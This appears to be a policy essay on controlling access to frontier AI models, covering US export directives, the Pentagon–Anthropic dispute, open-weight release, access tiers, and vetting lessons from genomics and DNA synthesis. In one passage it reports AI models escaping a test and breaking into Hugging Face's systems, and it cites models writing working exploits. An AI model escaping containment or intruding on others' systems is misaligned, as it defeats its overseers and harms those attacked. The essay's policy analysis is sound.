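The government's best reply is *distillation*, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers so that it gains some of the same abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers can produce a rough copy of the model, selling answers starts to look like exporting it. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

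Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but its directive restricted every foreigner. Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence gave BIS grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this basis unprecedented. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Kessler's comments in July suggest that BIS still believes it has the power to impose them.

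### When the user is the state

The government was also one of Anthropic's customers, and the two had already fallen out over how it could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a security danger to its systems (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026).

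The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides what counts as a legitimate purpose, though nobody doubted that the Pentagon was a legitimate user. The Pentagon can reasonably say that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. A commander also wouldn't want to discover during an operation that a contractor objected to it. Anthropic can reasonably say that it is free to choose what it sells and on what terms, and that it knows better than a buyer where its model is unreliable. The government could also buy a different model.

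If the state has the final say on which purposes are legitimate, it reviews its own requests as well as everyone else's. Critics see the same conflict of interest in companies that vet paying customers, although the state wants capabilities instead of revenue. A surveillance program may be secret, so voters and judges could take years to learn of it. But letting Anthropic decide would let a few unelected executives settle a question of war or civil liberties.

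Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

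The majority's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants developers to police how their models are used. A developer's continuing control of a model protects the public when the customer is a bank or a hospital, but when the customer is an army, it means that a private company could interfere with the army's work. A government that wants to avoid this will prefer a model it can run on its own computers, where the developer can't check how it is used.

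### What chip exporters have learned

Before a US company exports an advanced AI chip, it may have to find out who the buyer is and what the buyer wants it for. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess how well various checks work. One check compares the buyer's declared use with its line of business. If a company says it will train models for hospitals, the exporter searches corporate records for signs that the company has any connection to medicine. They rate this check's effectiveness as low.

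Buyers supply much of the evidence themselves, and they can forge documents. Someone on a blacklist can also set up a shell company with a plausible name to place the order. Avellar and Grunewald think that checking export documents, which has the same weakness, works on its own only against buyers with low to moderate sophistication. The foreign intelligence services that worry governments most are far more capable.

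More thorough checks on the buyer do somewhat better, and the paper rates them as medium. Exporters can use specialised software to search company filings for hidden owners or links to blacklisted firms. But these searches can't show what happens after the sale.

Visiting the data centre is one of the most effective methods, but it is expensive and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment they had already shipped. One of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

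A government that vetted users of hosted AI models would face the same shell companies as chip inspectors do, but it would have an advantage because a model provider can see each request, while a chip seller can't see what its customer computes. The provider can't see requests if the customer has the weights, and a copied model is even harder to trace than a smuggled chip because the original is still there when an inspector checks.

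Officials would also need help. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most practical checks rely on private companies working alongside it. They suggest that if the government regulated access to cloud computing, cloud providers could check whether customers' declared uses fit those customers' businesses. A government that controlled access to models would probably work similarly, setting the rules and supplying intelligence while developers did most of the checking.

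### The EU and China

The European Union leaves the choice of users to developers. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. For models that could cause the most serious harm, the code's examples of suitable safeguards include releasing a model in stages, for instance by limiting API access to vetted users or by not offering the weights for download at first. A company can choose other safeguards, and no European official draws up a list of approved customers.

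European rules also can't guarantee Europeans access to an American model, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found when the June directive cut it off from Mythos.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese developer would need permission to install such a model on a foreign bank's servers, but not to let the bank send the model questions over the internet. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had treated sending questions to a model as an export.

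China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The American framework also exempts open models from its review. Both governments are therefore most lenient with open models, whose users are the hardest to check later.

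## The case for open release without checking users

Some people think governments are right to be lenient with open models, and that developers should publish their models' weights without checking who uses them. They accept that a few people will misuse the models, but think that checking everyone does little to stop those few and greatly burdens everyone else.

The best-known recent statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to which other organisations could add their names. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signers in July, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. By 3 August there were more than 270. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both keep the weights of their strongest models private and OpenAI vets some of its customers. The letter therefore mainly defends having powerful open models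 at all, and many signers would not want every model to be open. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models."

Companies on both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Anthropic, the best-known sceptic of open release, sells access to closed models.

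### What supporters want from openness

One argument is that outsiders can examine an open model properly. Suppose a university group suspects that a model gives worse medical advice about older patients. If the model is hosted, the group can send it questions, but the provider can limit how many or change the model halfway through the study. With the weights, the group can ask a million questions and look at what happens inside the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns about the dangers of open models, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs the weights.

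The letter's signers also believe this scrutiny leads to better safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the opposite seems at least as likely. If outsiders find a weakness in an open model, they can publish a fix, but they can't make anyone install it.

Science also depends on researchers being able to repeat each other's experiments. Anyone using Fable 5 for a study last June lost access to it for 18 days, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as somebody keeps it. But rebuilding a model is harder than repeating an experiment on it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

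The Fable 5 shutdown also supports the argument for independence, since a company that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need to worry that a supplier will withdraw it. The ATOM Project, a 2025 campaign for "American Truly Open Models", calls for the United States to regain the lead in open models for similar reasons. Much of this independence currently comes from Chinese models. Mozilla found that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Those developers could stop publishing their models, but they couldn't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

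Open models also let people build things that no large company would sell. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. These are good reasons to leave small models alone, and any sensible scheme would exempt a model that recognises diseased leaves from checks. But they don't settle what to do about the most powerful models.

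Finally, supporters want the law to punish harmful acts, not decide in advance who may have a tool. The open-source movement has long taken this position. Its definition of open source forbids discrimination against people, groups or fields of work, which rules out both vetting and licences that restrict use. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's view that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". Punishment works reasonably well for ordinary crime, where the police can often find the culprit and the damage is limited. It works less well against someone who uses a downloaded model, because no provider has a record of what they asked, and a trial could not undo the harm of an epidemic.

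### The marginal risk argument

The most influential argument for openness doesn't depend on any of these benefits. At a 2023 workshop that Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes, the law professor Daniel Ho asked whether the marginal risk of these models made regulation necessary. Stamos reasoned in the same way when he said that Fable 5 posed no risk beyond that of other public models. Applied to checks on users, the argument goes like this:

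1. A check prevents harm only if the applicant can't get similar help elsewhere.
2. For most capabilities, the applicant can.
3. So the check costs more than it saves.

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people apply to use a model, and ten of them plan to do harm. A check on users stops five of the ten. Four of those five then download an open model that suits them nearly as well, so the check prevents one person from doing harm. If it also turns away 2% of the honest applicants, about 2,000 people lose a useful tool.

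With these made-up numbers, the check is worthwhile if the one remaining criminal wanted to shut down a city's hospitals, but not if they wanted to deface a website. So the conclusion follows from the two premises only if the harm is fairly small or the check has almost no chance of preventing it.

The claim that checks are useless when there is a substitute is mostly right, but the person has to be able to use the substitute. Mozilla reports that in September the best model that fitted on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below it. An amateur at home would therefore have to accept a much weaker model or rent bigger computers. Price isn't much of an obstacle, though. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,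 against $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

A check that fails to stop anyone can still help investigators by giving them a name. But it may also lead a suspicious applicant to switch from a hosted model, where somebody might notice them, to a downloaded one that nobody can monitor.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

Whether most people can find a substitute is something that researchers can measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. Raschka has signed the ATOM Project's petition, but the scores come from an independent testing firm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI have measured the gap in particular fields:

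| What the tests measured | Open model | How far behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open model, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
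| Cyber skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open models in general | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

For most everyday work, such as summarising a report or writing ordinary code, a model that is three or four months out of date is a good substitute for the latest one. In cybersecurity the gap can be wider, depending on the task. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the developer Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of attacking hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

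*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, reports something similar from tests of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The best closed models' advantage seemed to lie less in basic knowledge than in keeping a long operation going, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a result. Being turned away by a hosted provider therefore matters little to somebody who only wants to find a bug, but more to somebody planning a long intrusion into a well-defended network.

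These comparisons may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train for. Raschka's figures may also understate the closed laboratories' lead, since they may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

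None of the measurements in the table covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Some substitutes exist in biology, such as the open reimplementations of AlphaFold 3. But these figures can't show whether a refused applicant could find equivalent help with the knowledge that matters most, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

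### What defenders can do with a few months

A gap of several months can help defenders. AISI calls it preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Project Glasswing gave its partners this head start in finding flaws. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws the same day.

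The marginal risk argument couldn't have justified that release, because it depends on a substitute being available, and the first model with a new capability doesn't have one. The argument applies only once other models catch up, so somebody has to hold back until then.

Later developers can also misjudge the risk if each compares its model only with the most dangerous one already public, because each release may then look nearly harmless. After ten such releases, the public could have a model that none of those developers would have been willing to publish in one step. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, so it seems to have seen some of the danger.

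But a head start protects people only if the repairs reach them. Firefox's code is public, so a repair can appear in it before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could read such repairs and work out how to attack the flaws they fixed. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed one click from the victim. Defenders had already found and fixed these flaws, but anyone who hadn't received the update was still exposed.

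Defenders can use open models too. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports Papadatos's reply that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue and Papadatos may each be right about different defenders. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face has plenty of engineers who can put a new model to work the same day.

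Biology is an even harder case for open release. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years. If so, a delay of four or even ten months wouldn't help much. A developer who believed this would have to keep the weights private for years or publish a model without the dangerous knowledge.

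### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The marginal risk argument can serve as a rule for developers. If they can remove the dangerous part of a model before publishing it, nobody needs to check the users. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do.

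Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts worked by Moonshot's own standard. They raised the model's failure rate on the tasks from 9.5% to 19% and kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, which was already open. Without them, the model would have set a new record for open models on this test.

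The cuts removed only a small part of the new ability, however. Without them, the score would have risen by about 57 points over K3, and they took away 9.5 of those, roughly a sixth. The most likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Attacking a program requires reading its code, noticing a mistake and writing something that exploits it, and training a model to repair software improves all of these skills. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot cut material only from that later training, whatever K3 had already learned about hacking would still be there.

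Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5, but gives no score for the uncut version, so it isn't clear how much useful skill the model lost through the cuts. The scores also don't show whether the tasks the model can no longer solve are the most dangerous ones, or how easily someone could restore the missing material by fine-tuning.

Removal might work better for knowledge that has less to do with everyday tasks. Few people need to know how to enhance a pathogen, whereas millions need to debug code. But EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 could often reconstruct the dangerous proteins its developers had left out, which suggests that removal won't be simple even in biology.

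Removal also hurts the people whom openness is supposed to help. The letter's signers argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. A security tester who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a weaker tool because other people might misuse the full version, and can't get the missing capabilities by showing credentials. Anthropic's program lets testers who pass its checks use capabilities that are withheld from other users.

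### American policy since 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor these models and to act as they became more capable.

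Policy has mostly followed that advice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, and officials now do some of the monitoring that NTIA had in mind. But when NIST, the US standards institute, compared leading American and Chinese models after Kimi K3's release, it had to estimate K3's hacking ability from one set of 41 tasks, which is little evidence for deciding whether to act.

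In 2026 the argument shifted from what open models can do to who makes them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could sanction them, and another official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models.

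The White House's August framework exempted American open models, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) noted that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models. At the end of the month, the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

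Such a ban would do little to prevent misuse. As Amodei points out, it would stop American businesses from using Chinese models, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Amodei would instead require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. Many supporters of openness could accept this in principle, because it would test models without checking users. But they would disagree about what should happen when an open model fails.

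### Access by "legitimate need"

Toh and Jain would go much further than NTIA did. They propose three tiers of access for every kind of AI system. Tier 1 models would be for learning, and anyone could download them anonymously. Tier 2 models would be for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. Tier 3 models would be those at or near the frontier. Nobody could download these freely, and organisations would get access according to their "legitimate need", their ability to take responsibility, their technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse.

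A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), how serious the consequences could be in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A tutoring program for schools that could also carry out a cyberattack unaided would be in Tier 3, because its harmless purpose can't lower its capability rating.

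The formula leaves out what people can already get elsewhere. Suppose an American university trained a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro and wanted to publish it. By the marginal risk argument, the release would add little danger, since K3.1 Pro is already available to anyone. But if that level of capability counts as Tier 3, the university would have to keep its weights private, even though an attacker could download K3.1 Pro instead.

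Toh and Jain can reply that someone has to stop the series of small steps in which each release justifies the next. They accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect their plan to make such releases rarer, not to end them. But they don't define a legitimate need or list the evidence that would prove one. They recommend that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign the tiers, and that regulators coordinate across borders. Without China's cooperation, Moonshot could keep publishing models that an American regulator had placed in Tier 3.

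## Can reviewers tell legitimate purposes from harmful ones?

Toh and Jain don't explain how an organisation would prove a legitimate need, and it probably couldn't prove one completely. An applicant can show a reviewer a passport, a page on a university website, a grant letter and a biosafety officer's signature. If these are genuine, the reviewer knows who the applicant is, who employs them, and that someone has paid for or approved a particular project. The reviewer still doesn't know what the applicant privately intends, whether that will change, or what the applicant's colleagues will do with the results.

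A passport is no evidence of why someone wants to use a model. A grant is fairly good evidence, because a funder has read a plan and judged it worth paying for. To get one, an impostor would have had to invent a convincing project and perhaps carry some of it out. But a scientist could follow the approved plan and also use the same model for something else.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present 542 questions for testing which biology requests AI models refuse. They propose that models refuse the most dangerous questions from almost everyone and answer ordinary biology questions from anyone. For subjects in between, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses, they would give access to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. They warn that this access will be hard to manage because users may share credentials, impostors may fake them, institutions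 vary in how well they oversee their staff, and both identity and intent are difficult to verify.

Better technology can help with fakes and stolen passwords. OpenAI already makes individual Daybreak customers sign in with a physical security key, although a customer can still lend the key to a friend. Uneven oversight is harder to fix. A signature from a university whose biosafety committee reads every protocol is much stronger evidence than one from a university where a busy administrator signs whatever arrives. A reviewer in another country may not know which kind of university it is. To judge intent, the reviewer has only the applicant's word and what they can infer from the applicant's past.

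### Ten attackers among 10,000 applicants

Even a reviewer who is usually right will make a lot of mistakes when almost everyone is honest. Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply to use a powerful biology model and 10 of them mean harm. The provider's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest:

Attackers stopped: 10 × 90% = 9, so 1 gets in

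Honest applicants refused: 9,990 × 5% ≈ 500

Share of refusals that are correct: 9 ÷ (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

So more than 98% of the people the provider turns away have done nothing wrong, because honest applicants outnumber attackers by 999 to 1. The check still reduces the share of attackers, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of the people approved.

The next table changes one figure at a time. The fractions are averages, as if the provider repeated the exercise many times.

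| What changes | Attackers stopped | Attackers approved | Honest applicants refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| The check stops 99% of attackers | 9.9 | 0.1 | 500 | 1.9% |
| The check stops 50% of attackers | 5 | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |
| The check refuses 1% of honest applicants | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8.3% |
| The check refuses 0.1% of honest applicants | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47% |
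| 100 applicants are malicious | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 applicant is malicious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.2% |

Reviewers can greatly lower the odds that a refused applicant is innocent by wrongly refusing fewer people. Catching nearly every attacker makes the public safer but hardly changes those odds. Approving doubtful cases is an easy way to reduce wrongful refusals, but it also lets in more attackers. It is better to ask doubtful applicants for more evidence, since a phone call takes an honest biologist ten minutes and a refusal may end their project.

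The last two rows show why a real scheme is hard to judge. The same check can be right in 15% of its refusals or in 0.2% of them, depending on how many attackers apply, and no provider knows how many do.

Monitoring after approval can catch some of the attackers the check missed. Suppose it catches 80% of them before they do harm and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. With the original check, the average number of successful attackers falls from 1 to 0.2, and the provider has to investigate about 95 innocent people. Nearly all the alarms are false, but the reviewer can now read the person's requests.

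Monitoring could also let the provider relax the first check. If that check stopped only half the attackers but refused only 1% of honest applicants, five attackers would get in and monitoring would catch four. One would succeed, the same number as with the strict check alone. But the provider would refuse about 100 honest people instead of 500, though it would later question roughly 100 other honest users.

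This is probably too optimistic, because it treats the two checks as independent. Someone who can forge a convincing research career may also know how to make dangerous requests look routine. If so, monitoring is least likely to catch the attackers who get past the first check.

### Why one mistake matters more for a download

If a provider wrongly approves someone and hands over the model's weights, monitoring can't make up for the mistake. The approved person can also copy the model for people who never applied. A provider that hosts the model itself can at least close the account when it discovers the mistake.

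For a download, then, the average number of attackers who get in matters less than the chance that any of them does. If each of the ten attackers has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To bring that below 5%, the check would have to stop about 99.5% of attackers. A check that works fairly well for a hosted model could therefore be nearly useless for a downloadable one, even with the same reviewers and applicants.

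### What genomic data committees have found

Reviewers in genetics have judged research purposes for years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health and other traits. Researchers who want its restricted data must apply to a data access committee. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) explains that such committees check whether the data's conditions allow the proposed use, whether the researcher is qualified and permitted to have the data, and whether the project has the ethical and regulatory approvals it needs.

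Reviewing requests for genetic data is easier than reviewing requests to use an AI model, because the people who gave their DNA signed consent forms that set out the permitted uses. A committee that receives a proposal for heart disease research can check whether the participants agreed to it, but a reviewer who receives a request to use a model's knowledge of virology has no equivalent form to check.

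The committees approve most requests. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in April 2025 that NIH had received about 47,200 requests for restricted genetic data in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78%. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports higher approval rates for data from two large cancer screening trials. Between November 2012 and October 2016, reviewers approved 199 of 215 requests for one trial's data (93%) and 214 of 240 for the other's (89%). They refused the rest mainly because the data couldn't answer the researcher's question, so a refusal rate doesn't show how often reviewers find a harmful purpose.

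Approval can take months. Of the 80 dbGaP users surveyed in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), 30 got their first data in less than three months and another 30 waited three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) gives a similar average of two to three months for a simple application, and up to six for a complicated one. Legal review at the researcher's own university takes up some of that time.

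Committees also differ in how they decide. According to a survey of their members in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 11% of committees let one member process a request, while 37% involve the whole committee. For the final decision, 41% require unanimity, 41% take a majority vote and 15% leave it to the chair. An application that worries one member out of five could therefore fail at a committee that requires unanimity and pass at one that takes a majority vote, much as medical review boards have treated the same study differently.

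Software can make these decisions more consistent. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe a system in which researchers label their request with standard terms, such as "biomedical research", and an algorithm compares the labels with the uses that the dataset allows. In a test on 51 requests, it matched the human committee's decision every time. Because the test was small, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%. A bigger limitation is that the algorithm assumes the researcher's labels are true. The perfect score suggests that much of a committee's work is matching a stated purpose to a rule, which is useful but doesn't show whether the researcher is telling the truth.

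### Thirty-eight violations in 42,292 approvals

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports that by July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, or 0.1%. This percentage doesn't measure how often NIH approved requests it should have rejected.

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes many mistakes that were not the users' fault. Some scientists submitted data from people who hadn't agreed to share it, and NIH mislabelled several datasets. Committees approved two requests by accident. A software bug recorded one refusal as an approval, and the researcher then downloaded the data.

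In seven cases, approved researchers did work beyond what they had been approved to do. These cases come closest to what a model provider would worry about, although none of the descriptions suggests that the researcher wanted to hurt anyone. NIH suspended their access for three months, or for six when the work also broke the conditions attached to the data. One of the seven had noticed the error and reported it.

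NIH may also have missed violations. GAO counted 40 more confirmed cases between July 2018 and May 2024. There were roughly 37,000 approvals in one year of that period alone. NIH learned of the cases from researchers' annual renewals and final reports, from researchers who confessed, and from whistleblowers. It didn't proactively audit whether approved users were following its security rules. A researcher who broke the rules, left it out of the annual report and told no one would probably not be counted.

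The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had an even better record, with no security incidents in its genetic research by September 2024. But GAO found that one CDC centre relied on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own misuse. The lack of known violations is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

NIH also had trouble confirming applicants' identities. In 2023, about 7% of requests came from countries that the US government considers a security concern, almost all from China. The committees approved these at about the same rate as the others. A small number of such requests raised doubts about whether the request or the person was genuine, and in April 2024 NIH told the committees to reject all new requests from those countries. It said that reviewing them took too much work and that it would probably have to reject many anyway. None of the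 40 confirmed violations involved these countries. Without audits, NIH had no good way to tell whether the committees were right to treat these applicants like the others or were missing something.

One NIH program, *All of Us*, watches its users more closely. Researchers must analyse its health and genetic data, collected from people across the United States, on the program's own cloud platform. The program runs random audits, and its software raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data. This resembles hosted access to a model. Even so, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025) that NIH hadn't made sure its contractor limited approved users' access as the program's policies required.

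### What DNA synthesis firms ask their customers

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI providers, because most orders are harmless but some could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. When an order contains a *sequence of concern*, meaning DNA that could contribute to a dangerous organism or toxin, the company is supposed to learn more about the customer.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance, from the US government, the UK government, an industry consortium and the international standards body ISO. Under all four, firms should verify every customer's identity and, for sequences of concern, also obtain evidence that the customer is legitimate and a written description of how they will use the DNA.

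The guidance differs on what counts as evidence. For these riskier orders, the British government and the industry consortium recommend government ID, which the US and ISO documents don't mention. Only the two governments recommend asking about the institution's biosafety officer. Comparing the customer's stated use with their research history or business plans is the step that might expose a false purpose, but three of the documents cover it only partly or by implication, and ISO's doesn't cover it.

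Customers often give only "research purposes" as their reason. A fuller answer may not help much, because few people can assess every kind of biology. At one workshop, the organisers asked a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering to judge orders related to a plant disease, the malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, among others, and the participant came away with more sympathy for people who review orders professionally.

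The Geneva non-profit IBBIS has tried to reduce firms' reliance on these descriptions. Its order form asks for a biosafety officer or similar professional to sign off the work. If one does, the firm needn't judge the purpose itself. In an early draft, IBBIS expected every established institution to provide this sign-off. It then learned that some highly regarded laboratories have no formal approval process, so firms can now consider other evidence, such as publications, grants and business plans. Carter and colleagues add that even detailed approvals don't list everyone who might work on a project or every sequence they might order. The firm has to trust the institution on those points.

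Firms also don't agree on who is legitimate. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) found no consensus on whether a scientist needs relevant publications to order a sequence of concern, or whether company registration is enough for a start-up that makes diagnostic tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's checks for AI tools use much the same kinds of evidence, so reviewers using them would face the same uncertainty.

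In late 2023, Kane and Parker interviewed or took written answers from 18 organisations involved in DNA synthesis for *Screening State of Play* (2024). They had approached 56, and most of those that took part belonged to the industry consortium, so the sample probably leans towards careful firms. Even so, practices varied widely, and only seven organisations regularly or randomly evaluated their own screening. Some of the others thought automation made this unnecessary. The usual test was to run known dangerous sequences through the system, which doesn't measure how well staff recognise dishonest customers. Chan and colleagues warn that sequence screening may also miss some dangerous sequences.

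Checking documents is becoming cheaper. Carter and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which leading AI models, connected to databases of publications and sanctions, matched the accuracy of human experts at about a tenth of the cost. This should help firms decide faster whether a customer is a real scientist. But a real scientist with the right publications could also do a great deal of damage.

### The trusted insider

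In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, and that he had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so the case never went to trial.

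Doubts about the evidence remain. The FBI used genetic tests to link the spores to a flask in Ivins's laboratory. It also asked a National Research Council committee to review the science, and in 2011 the committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that its case had never depended on the science alone.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, checking his documents would not have stopped him. He had a confirmed identity, a government employer, relevant expertise and an official reason to handle anthrax. A more intrusive check might have worked. A panel of behavioural experts reported in 2011 that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had looked into it. But the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed. Identifying one dangerous person in advance is much harder, because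 thousands of other people have had mental health treatment and will never hurt anyone. AI companies also should not read their customers' medical records.

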